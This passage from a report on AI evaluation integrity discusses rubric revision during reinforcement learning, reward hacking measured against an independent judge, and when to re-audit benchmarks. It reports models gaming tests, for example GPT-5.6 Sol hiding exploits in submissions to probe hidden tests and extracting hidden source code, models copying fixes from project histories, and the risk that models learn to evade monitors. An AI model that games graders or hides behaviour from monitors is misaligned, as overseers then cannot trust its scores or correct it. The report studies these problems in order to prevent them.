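Wang and colleagues argue for searching for holes in advance because reviewing transcripts can reveal an exploit only after a model has used it. Reviewing every run is also expensive, and LLM judges miss some exploits. Bercovich and colleagues measured how much a judge depends on seeing the model's reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered the judge's AUC from 0.97 to 0.92, so the judge is still useful without it but makes more mistakes. AUC here is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest attempt.

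However, an attacker looks only for unearned passes. It won't notice a test that rejects correct work, and the repairs it prompts can create more such tests. It may also lead designers to spend time on holes that no model would use. And it can't help when a task's grader can't observe what matters. One Terminal-Bench task requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Zhong and colleagues say that a grader inside that environment can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion. A transcript would usually show which the model did.

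*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, uses both methods. Before release, its developers told models to look for weaknesses in the graders, and they found and patched 12 exploits. They repeat the attacks as the software that runs the models changes. They also reviewed 1,300 transcripts of ordinary attempts, because a pass or fail from the grader doesn't show whether the model passed by using an exploit, or tried one, undid it and failed.

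It makes sense to combine attacks on the evaluation with transcript review, because a successful attack shows that an exploit is possible and a transcript shows whether a model used one. A failed attack is evidence only about that attacker and the number of attempts it had, so it can't prove that no hole is left. Clean transcripts can't prove this either, since the next model may behave differently.

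Evaluators can also plant a hole deliberately and see which models use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this by adding hidden solutions and readable tests to tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every model then has a known opportunity to cheat, so differences between models are easier to interpret than in ordinary transcripts. But the method detects only the planted hacks. The researchers chose version 2.1 because its maintainers had revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, which should have left fewer unknown holes. Luo and colleagues still found some violations in that version.

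## Can a rubric be revised while training continues?

The attack-and-repair loops for test-based graders finish before anyone relies on the repaired tasks. A rubric is a list of sentences, so developers can also revise it between training steps. Several teams have done this, and their models score somewhat better than models trained on fixed rubrics, though other models did most of the grading.

### Adding criteria as new habits appear

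In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for "deep research", which means searching the web and scientific papers and then writing a long answer with citations. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and uses them to write an initial set of criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout training.

At each training step, the model being trained writes several answers to a question. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, their search results and the current rubric, then proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward something useful in an answer that the rubric doesn't cover. Negative criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word so that the citations always match.

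To keep the list short, a program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same grade, then keeps the remaining ones whose grades vary most. This suits GRPO, which uses only differences between answers to the same question. But once the model stops producing a bad behavior, every answer passes the criterion against it, so the program deletes that criterion. If the behavior returns, GPT-4.1 has to identify it again.

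Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. In separate runs, leaving out the evolving criteria lowered scores on three of those benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on a rubric at all, rather than from revising it. Giving the rubric writer search results also helped when the rubric stayed fixed, raising the average in short runs from 55.6 to 56.7.

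### Comparing the model with an earlier version

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start from human-written rubrics. At each training step, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from a reference model, which is either the model before training or the model from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences within each pair and turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. It then removes duplicates, leaving about eight criteria. These apply only to the current step, and the next comparison starts again from the human-written rubric.

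They want to catch habits such as self-praise. A model may learn to write that its advice is the most relevant, and the grader may accept the claim. A general rubric can easily miss this, but the habit should stand out beside an answer from a model that hasn't learned it.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose an answer's true value is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric omits some of them. Since each grade is 0 or 1, the omitted criteria can change an answer's score by at most their total weight, W. The error in the training update is then at most

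W · √E[‖∇ log π‖²]

where the square root measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers W and so lowers the largest possible error. But the argument assumes that the judge grades perfectly and that every added criterion belongs in the true list. A mistaken criterion adds an error that the formula leaves out.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and report gains of up to 8% over training on the human-written rubrics alone. Using the previous step's model as the reference worked about as well as using the original model. This is a little surprising, because consecutive versions should differ very little, so a slowly growing habit would be hard to see by comparing them. Some of the gain may come from more detailed criteria rather than from catching new habits.

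### Rewriting a criterion the model has learned to satisfy

Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't help if the judge misreads the existing ones. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 70%. Some of the answers may never have contained the required content, and GPT-5.5 may have failed to delete some of it, but these rates are too high to blame entirely on the editing.

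In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The model should ask where the patient lives. If the criterion is only that the answer "considers the patient's location", the model can get credit just for saying that guidelines differ between regions. The rewritten criterion is that the answer "asks for the patient's location".

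For illustration, suppose this criterion is worth 4 points, stating a schedule is worth 6, and the model writes four answers.

| Answer | Score with the old wording | Score with the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a schedule but ignores location | 6 | 6 |
| Asks where the patient lives | 4 | 4 |
| Says that guidelines differ between regions | 4 | 0 |
| Offers general reassurance | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

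GRPO reinforces the remark about guidelines under the old wording, where it scores above the group's average, and discourages it under the new wording, where it scores below. Giving the old criterion more weight would have made things worse, because the remark scored as high on it as the question did.

The new wording can also cause a false failure. An answer that gives the schedule for each region without asking where the patient lives would probably serve the patient well but get no credit for location.

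### How MetaRubric decides what to change

MetaRubric trains in stages and keeps the rubric fixed within each stage. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's credit is the lowest of these scores. Each question also has a second version in which one fact differs, such as the patient's age, so that it is harder for a generic answer to do well on both.

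At the end of a stage, criteria that the model fails unusually often gain weight. Fan and Yoon group similar criteria and multiply each group's base weight by exp(τ), where τ changes by

0.1 × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate).

A group that fails 70% of the time when the average is 40% gains about 3% in weight. No weight can rise more than 20% above its base, and a frequently missed minor criterion can't outweigh a comparable essential one.

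A language model then proposes a clearer wording for one criterion, using an answer from the latest stage. The new wording must bring the judge's decisions closer to reference judgements on 20 other cases, and a separate review must confirm that it preserves the original requirement. Without that review, the rubric could drift towards what the model being trained already writes, much as some participants in Shankar and colleagues' study relaxed their criteria after seeing outputs.

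On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed rubric by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points on three models. But changing the training algorithm helped nearly as much. Fan and Yoon also tested three other algorithms, and the best of these came within 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points of MetaRubric (0.2 points is one of the 500 test questions).

Other results are also hard to interpret because each setting had only one training run. When Fan and Yoon froze the wording and weights but kept the rest of MetaRubric, the smallest Qwen model's score on HealthBench-Hard fell from 13.0 to about 9.9, below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. Either the other parts of MetaRubric lower the score on their own, or scores vary by about this much from run to run.

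Fan and Yoon also trained the same starting model again using MetaRubric's final rubric, without further revision, and the model scored only 9.0. A rubric that suits a model late in training may work poorly for one that is just starting, so developers shouldn't assume they can reuse the revised version.

Fan and Yoon report that 4,727 of the HealthBench criteria (45%) changed at least once. Their published settings leave room for far fewer changes, because they allow one proposed revision per stage and three passes through the data. The limit may apply to each question separately, which could explain the difference.

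### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes all its rubric repairs before training starts. In its method, RubricArmor, an attacker model writes an answer that gets full marks but has a serious fault. For a question about the capital of France, the first rubric checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. If another model call confirms that the fault matters, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision stays if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

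On pairs of answers for which the better one was already known, rubrics written directly by a model identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, those from the best rival method 74.0%, and RubricArmor's 77.1%. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer.

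Three small models trained on these rubrics got the best results on 13 of 15 measures, although eight of those leads were under one point. RubricArmor also led on every measure that corrected for length or style. These results are indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not track hacking during training. An attacker may also miss exploits that a model will find over hundreds of training steps.

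### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues at Scale AI (a different team) published in August 2026, leaves the criteria unchanged. At each step, the training program ignores a random subset of them when calculating the reward. It ignores the same criteria for every answer to a question, so the answers' scores remain comparable.

Dropping criteria at random is meant to make narrow tricks less dependable. Suppose one answer is 6 points ahead of its group's average because of a single criterion, while another is 1 point ahead on each of six criteria. If the program drops half the criteria at random, both are 3 points ahead on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 6 or 0, while the second's is usually between 2 and 4. The noisier reward should slow learning from the first answer. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established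 explanation.

Hacking is measured by grading the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The benchmark questions and criteria do not appear in training. If one judge were just more lenient, the gap between the scores would stay about the same. In the main medical run with a fixed rubric, the two scores moved in opposite directions and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. This is good evidence of hacking unless the stronger judge also became less accurate as the answers changed.

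The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training.

| Model size | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout runs, the medical run with the 4-billion-parameter model, and the repeat scored 23.1. Judged by that score, dropout had no benefit.

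Dropout also slows the decline more than it raises the peak. The largest model's best medical score was 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half of it dropped. A developer who regularly ran the stronger judge could get almost the same result without dropout by stopping training at the peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the rubric dropped, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric.

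Duplicate criteria weaken the method. The rubric about nursemaid's elbow has three criteria about the injury becoming rare after age five. If the program drops each with a probability of one half, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. So Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the medical setting, which was repeated, and in the earlier pair of runs there, block dropout did 1.1 points worse.

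They also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differed most. The late medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 for the unaltered rubric. DR Tulu selects its added criteria in a similar way, so it may have the same problem, but a difference of 1.2 points between single runs is weak evidence.

### When the reviser and the judge make the same mistakes

A model that revises a rubric can fix only the faults it notices. In MetaRubric, GPT-5.4-mini grades the answers, proposes the new wording, reviews it and supplies the reference judgements. The same model still gave credit in 70% of cases after GPT-5.5 had deleted the required content. If it misreads a criterion in the same way in each role, the new wording can pass every check and still reward the wrong answers. GPT-5.5 graded the final benchmarks, so it might catch some of these mistakes, but only after training.

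RubricArmor uses one model as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, and a different one to apply the rubric. Its developers acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can carry over into the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which also improves rubrics by comparing answers, notes that a language model may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code. Using models from several companies would probably reduce these errors, except for those the models share. DR Tulu's search results and Rezaei and colleagues' human-written rubrics add information that doesn't come from the reviser, which seems more useful than asking the same model again.

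### Scores under a changing rubric

Revising a rubric can change an answer's score even when the answer stays the same. Suppose an answer earns 14 of 20 points, or 70%. If the reviser adds a 5-point criterion that the answer doesn't meet, the score drops to 14/25, or 56%. If the reviser instead adds a 5-point penalty that applies to the answer, the score under DR Tulu's formula is (14 − 5)/20, or 45%, because penalties don't count towards the maximum.

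Revising the rubric during training doesn't disrupt an individual training step, because GRPO compares answers graded against the same criteria. But a developer can't use the training curve to measure progress, because the score may fall when the rubric becomes stricter or rise when the reviser adds criteria the model already meets. Rezaei and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on a fixed set of questions whose rubrics contain none of the added criteria. Rubric Dropout calculates the full-rubric score at every step, which requires no extra grading because the judge already grades all the criteria.

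### Added criteria can be exploited too

A model that no longer gets credit for saying that guidelines differ may learn to end every answer by asking where the patient lives, even when location is irrelevant. Whoever revises the rubric would then need to specify when the question is appropriate. Each repair removes one easy way to score points but may lead the model to learn another, as in the KernelBench task that needed five repairs.

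Revising a rubric during training helps because the reviser sees the model's new habits soon after they appear. But a new criterion may reward a habit instead of penalizing it. DR Tulu uses GPT-4.1 to write criteria for the strengths of the current answers, and if GPT-4.1 mistakes confident padding for thoroughness, the next step will reward padding. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always score best on the benchmarks, and suggest that some of these models may have learned to suit the training judge's preferences.

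### Which methods people have checked

In the main comparisons of all five methods, language models graded the open-ended answers. People contributed in other ways.

| Method | Grader of open-ended answers in the tests | Human contribution to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | The benchmarks' LLM judges | Wrote or checked the benchmark rubrics |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the researchers' own test sets | Wrote the test rubrics |
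| MetaRubric | GPT-5.5 | Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and experts labelled the PubMedQA answers |
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1 | None in grading the trained models |
| Rubric Dropout | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria |

Even when a physician writes the criterion, a model still judges whether an answer meets it. The PubMedQA results test against human judgement more directly, because a program can compare an answer of yes, no or maybe with the expert's label. Rezaei and colleagues also used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. These tests can show whether a model's final answer is right, but not whether a long explanation is clear or safe.

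Shao and colleagues also worked with medical experts on 47 questions about genetic diseases and counted how many expert-identified facts each system's report included. This compares DR Tulu with other systems, so it doesn't show whether evolving rubrics work better than fixed ones. A more direct test would have specialists blindly compare answers from two models, one trained with rubric revision and one without.

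### Why some checks should stay out of training

If a check becomes part of the reward, the model may learn to pass it without improving in the way the check was meant to detect. Similarly, training a model against a monitor for bad behaviour can teach it to hide the behaviour rather than stop.

In MetaRubric, a small language model reads each answer and takes a multiple-choice quiz on the facts the answer should contain. Its quiz results contribute to the training reward, and Fan and Yoon also use the quiz, with new questions, as a test. MetaRubric scored 3.2 to 5.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on this test, but the trained model could have learned to write in a way that suits this particular reader. Fan and Yoon acknowledge that the gains reflect something the model was trained to do. A different reader, or people taking the quiz, would have given more independent evidence.

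In their survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) look forward to rubrics that emerge from a model's own behaviour during training instead of being imposed from outside. That may be a good way to produce training rewards, but such rubrics would be poor evidence that training had worked, because the model's behaviour would have shaped the standard.

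A developer therefore needs at least one judge, and preferably some human-written criteria, that neither the reward nor the reviser uses. Keeping a strong judge out of training probably makes the rewards worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found much lower exploitation rates with the stronger of their training judges. A developer who moves the best available judge into training for this reason needs another check that training doesn't use.

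A check can lose some of its independence even if it is never part of the reward. Yang and colleagues kept their stronger judge out of training, but they also used its scores to compare five dropout rates. Choosing the best of five favours lucky runs as well as good settings, so the chosen dropout rate needs a fresh run and preferably a different test. An outside judge also loses some independence if a developer rewrites the rubric every time the judge finds a fault. The developer should still fix the fault, but then needs new questions to test whether the fix worked.

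## When should an evaluation be reviewed again, and what happens to old scores?

An evaluation needs further reviews even if developers keep it out of training, because models change and people find new uses for old evaluations. Evaluators can't re-audit everything constantly, so they have to decide which events justify a new review. When a review finds a flaw, they also have to decide what to do about the scores already published.

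### Events that should prompt a review

The most common reason to review an evaluation again is a new generation of models. The new models may exploit a loophole that earlier ones couldn't, and they may solve tasks whose tests reject correct work. The review can start with just the new models' passes on the hardest tasks and their failures on tasks that most models pass.

A jump on one evaluation is a more specific warning, as it was at Poolside, but it stands out only if the other evaluations don't share the same flaw. A model that reads project histories could improve on SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench together, because both had that flaw. An oddly low score or a sudden fall in detected cheating also needs explaining. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warns that future models that show far fewer bad tendencies may have learned to evade detection.

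When scores approach the ceiling, faulty tasks may account for most of the remaining failures. The ceiling can be well below 100%, so evaluators should look into a plateau at any level. For SWE-bench Verified, the ceiling may have been about 84% for a model that didn't cheat. A harder benchmark built by the same method needs the same review. The Center for AI Safety switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro for a clearer signal of advanced coding ability, but then had to patch the project histories in its copies.

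An evaluation should also be reviewed again when its harness changes. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A new harness may give models a tool or a network connection that leads to the answers, or it may break a task that used to work.

Evaluators should also review an evaluation when someone starts to use it as a training reward or for a safety decision, because a review for one of these uses doesn't cover the other. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted the benchmark partly for its Preparedness Framework, in which the ability to do software engineering independently was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. The engineers who checked the tasks looked for faults that make a model look less capable than it is, which is the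 dangerous error when a low score means fewer precautions. A developer who trains on the same tasks has to worry more about tests that accept bad work, because the model will learn to exploit them.

### Events or a fixed calendar?

Reviewing an evaluation once a year would be simple but too slow. SWE-Bench Pro came out in September 2025, so its first yearly review would have been due in September 2026. By then, Poolside had caught its model copying fixes, a major index had dropped the benchmark, and OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation.

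Relying only on events has a different weakness, because somebody has to notice the event and want to act on it. A developer whose model has just jumped to first place has little reason to look for a fault. Some faults also cause no noticeable event, such as the changed websites in OSWorld or o3's rare lookups on SWE-bench Verified. It therefore makes sense to review an evaluation when one of these events occurs, or by a set date, perhaps six months ahead, if none does.

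### What organizations have committed to

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has the most demanding practice. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that averages three tests of coding agents. On two of them, the company checks passing attempts for reward hacking, and it publishes a reward hacking rate only after reviewing every pass. Each new model therefore gets a partial re-audit. However, software and LLM judges do the checking, and they look only for unearned passes, not for correct work marked wrong.

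Other organizations commit to less. METR looks for cheating and normally counts it as failure. Epoch AI publishes full transcripts for most of the benchmarks it runs, and said it planned to link every result to the exact version of the code that produced it. In its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI writes that the evaluations it tracks need to be valid because they inform its deployment and safety decisions, but it doesn't commit to a date or an event for the next audit. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI don't commit to one on their methodology pages either.

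Official guidance is voluntary too. CAISI advises evaluators to think more about loopholes as models get better at solving problems, but it is not a regulator and can't require them to. Dubois and colleagues' guide recommends rechecking an LLM judge whenever its model changes. *BetterBench* (2024) lists 46 good practices covering a benchmark's whole lifecycle, and found large differences in quality among the 24 benchmarks it assessed. Laws and developers' own safety frameworks may impose further duties.

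### One model with three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat unearned passes. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

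METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
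| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The estimates are uncertain partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

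Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved all of them. Leaving the attempts out assumes that Sol would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it tends to cheat when it gets stuck. In Jain's tests, Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks on which it had copied, but nobody has published a similar test of Sol. For that, METR would have to close the holes and rerun the affected tasks.

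The choice also determines whether Sol ranks somewhat behind or far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation.

METR still had to judge how dangerous Sol was. Based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was probably the best evidence available, but the other scores could also include unearned passes.

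### Re-scoring and rerunning

If the fault is in the grader, an evaluator can often re-score saved outputs without rerunning any models. Terminal-Bench 4.1 kept the tasks and environments of version 4.0 but changed the graders, so Artificial Analysis ran the new graders on its saved outputs. An attempt keeps its old score if the new grader can't handle it, or if the score changed only because the grader gives different results from run to run. These exceptions are sensible, but the published score may then combine results from two graders, so readers would need to know how many attempts kept their old scores.

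Saved outputs can also be used to answer new questions. METR (2026) had four project maintainers review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's runs. The maintainers judged many of the patches not good enough to accept. METR didn't need to run the models again, though the review covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 tasks.

Old transcripts are less useful for comparing how often models cheat. CAISI searched transcripts from different models, which had made different numbers of attempts on different benchmarks. It warns that its figures include only the cheating its search tool detected, and that the search may have missed some.

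If the fault is in the harness, the evaluator has to run the model again, not just re-score its old answers, because a copied answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task. Epoch AI reran key models in February 2026, after a major upgrade to its harness for SWE-bench Verified. Their scores rose significantly, and Epoch's default graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. Old models that nobody reruns are therefore missing from that graph, and rerunning a model may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

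Subtracting a fixed number of points from the old scores would not correct them, because sealing the harness lowered some models' scores far more than others' in Jain's tests at Cursor.

### Warnings and new versions

Repairing an evaluation can take weeks, and a warning protects readers until it is done. Epoch AI posted a notice about FrontierMath a month before releasing the corrected version. In it, Epoch AI gave the share of problems with suspected errors, said most of these errors were probably real, and promised updated scores after a human review.

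That notice was more useful than the "Flawed" label on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The page doesn't define the term, so readers can't tell whether to discount the scores slightly or ignore them. It also still gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors, although OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%.

A new version should have its own name and its own list of results. Epoch AI does this for FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched in June 2026 with unusually thorough checks. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of the software projects involved wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Each maintainer had to try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution that differed from the reference and check whether the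 grader rejected it. Cognition also asked Devin to look for new ways to cheat.

These checks cover both kinds of error, but the launch post doesn't mention models looking up solutions online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, models in that version may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run gets zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution. Epoch AI rates this version "Not enough info" and lists version 2.0 separately. Even a carefully checked evaluation was therefore revised twice within about five months.

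### Replacing SWE-Bench Pro

Retiring a benchmark prevents people from relying on bad scores, but its replacement usually measures something slightly different. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, although the history flaw in SWE-Bench Pro had been publicly reported the year before. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its own audit. It did not name another benchmark, but called for experienced software developers to build new ones specifically to test models.

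The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index in mid-June, because some models had copied solutions from the project histories. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 came first with 77.

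GPT-5.5 had not changed. It had scored 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro part of the index and 64 to 84 on the other tests. If the three parts had equal weight, as they do now, its DeepSWE score must have been about 64. Replacing the 31 with a 64 adds 11 points to the average, which is the whole rise.

Stopping other models from copying can't raise GPT-5.5's own score, so most of its gain must come from the change of tasks. The index had used a hard selection from SWE-Bench Pro, and such selections tend to have a higher share of faulty tests. A copied solution passes a faulty test that a model's own solution may fail. Copying may therefore have helped models in the old ranking both by supplying solutions and by getting them past faulty tests, but the change of tasks alone can't show this. Running every model on the same selection with the histories removed would have been a better test.

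The replacement did not last long either. In September, Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of DeepSWE with the same 113 tasks and a separate grading environment. It replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode 1.1 in October, then moved to its own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0 in November.

### Objections to frequent revision

Revising a benchmark can break comparisons over time, but so can leaving it unchanged if newer models exploit it and older ones didn't. The Artificial Analysis index went through eight versions between May and November 2026, so nobody can draw a meaningful trend line through its scores. Comparability was one of Epoch AI's reasons for leaving the later project histories in its SWE-bench packages in 2025.

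Evaluators can preserve some comparisons by running a few models on both versions of the evaluation, or by reporting separate scores on the unchanged tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of 89 tasks, so results on the other 61 could still be compared directly with older ones. The reliability of that comparison depends on how thorough the review was, because the unchanged tasks may contain flaws it missed.

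Another objection is that repeated reviews are expensive. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor replies that benchmark developers should fix bugs as software developers do, accept corrections from anyone, and rerun models only on the tasks that changed. Rerunning only those tasks would have cut the number of reruns for Terminal-Bench 2.1 by about two-thirds, but it doesn't help when a flaw in the harness affects every task. Expert work is also expensive. At 40 hours a task, writing FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, although reviewing a task should take far less time than writing it. OpenAI argues that models now make it practical to find flaws that were too expensive for people to look for before.

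The hardest objection to answer is that interested parties can choose which flaws to fix. Suppose two models each score 70% on 500 tasks. An auditor finds 30 tasks that wrongly fail only the first model and 30 that wrongly fail only the second. If the auditor fixes only the first 30, the first model rises to 76% and the second stays at 70%. Each correction is right, but the first model now ranks higher when fixing all 60 tasks would have left the two tied at 76%.

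To prevent this, auditors can choose which tasks to examine before they know which models passed them. They can also publish every flaw they find, including those they decide not to fix, and report how each one affects each model's score. Most auditors have a stake in the result, but they can still take both steps.

### Who should do the audit?

Many of the organizations that audited these benchmarks had something to gain. OpenAI withdrew its support from a benchmark on which GPT-5.5 had done badly in a prominent index. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, while launching its rival benchmark DeepSWE, published an audit showing that Claude models read the answers in SWE-Bench Pro's project histories. Poolside and Jain found the same flaw, which supports Datacurve's finding despite its conflict of interest.

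Lu and colleagues write that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere in the same post, they make a different claim, that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

An independent auditor may have to give up some independence to get access. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which makes cheating easier to detect. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat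 the evaluation as formal oversight.

Funding can create a conflict too. OpenAI supports FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs and corrects. Epoch AI funds its benchmarking mostly through philanthropic grants and donations, but it also does some commissioned work. When others run a benchmark, Epoch AI relies on the benchmark's creators to verify the results, so it hasn't necessarily checked every score on its website.

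Dividing the work would help. The people who built the evaluation know what each task was meant to test, and the model's developer has the fullest transcripts. An outside group could choose the sample, set the rules for counting unearned passes and publish the result, with the developer able to remove only confidential details. Publishing transcripts also lets others check the work, as METR did when it reused Epoch AI's runs. For private benchmarks, evaluators can't publish everything without giving away the tasks. Epoch AI, for example, shows transcripts for only ten public FrontierMath questions.

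### What a published score should include

Evaluators can measure different things under the same benchmark name. According to Epoch AI, developers tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch AI uses 484. These omissions probably matter little, but settings can matter more. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the GPQA Diamond science questions, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in settings, and notes that evaluators often don't report the prompt or sampling temperature.

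A score should come with the version of the tasks and grader, the harness and its settings, the number of tasks and attempts, and the rules on network access. It should also come with the share of unearned passes and an explanation of how the evaluator found and counted them. Artificial Analysis reports the percentage of all attempts that passed but then got zero for reward hacking. It advises readers to interpret the rates within each benchmark, because its checks differ across benchmarks.

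Suppose a model legitimately passes 67% of its attempts and the evaluator disqualifies another 4%. The score is 67% if the disqualified attempts count as failures, about 70% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 71% if they count as passes. The choice makes little difference here, and publishing the 4% lets readers see that. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the model's time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

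A developer could report every detail of five scores and still leave out a sixth that looked worse. Baack et al. (2026) point out that the benchmarks developers highlight at a model's release are a curated subset and probably don't reflect everything the developers ran.
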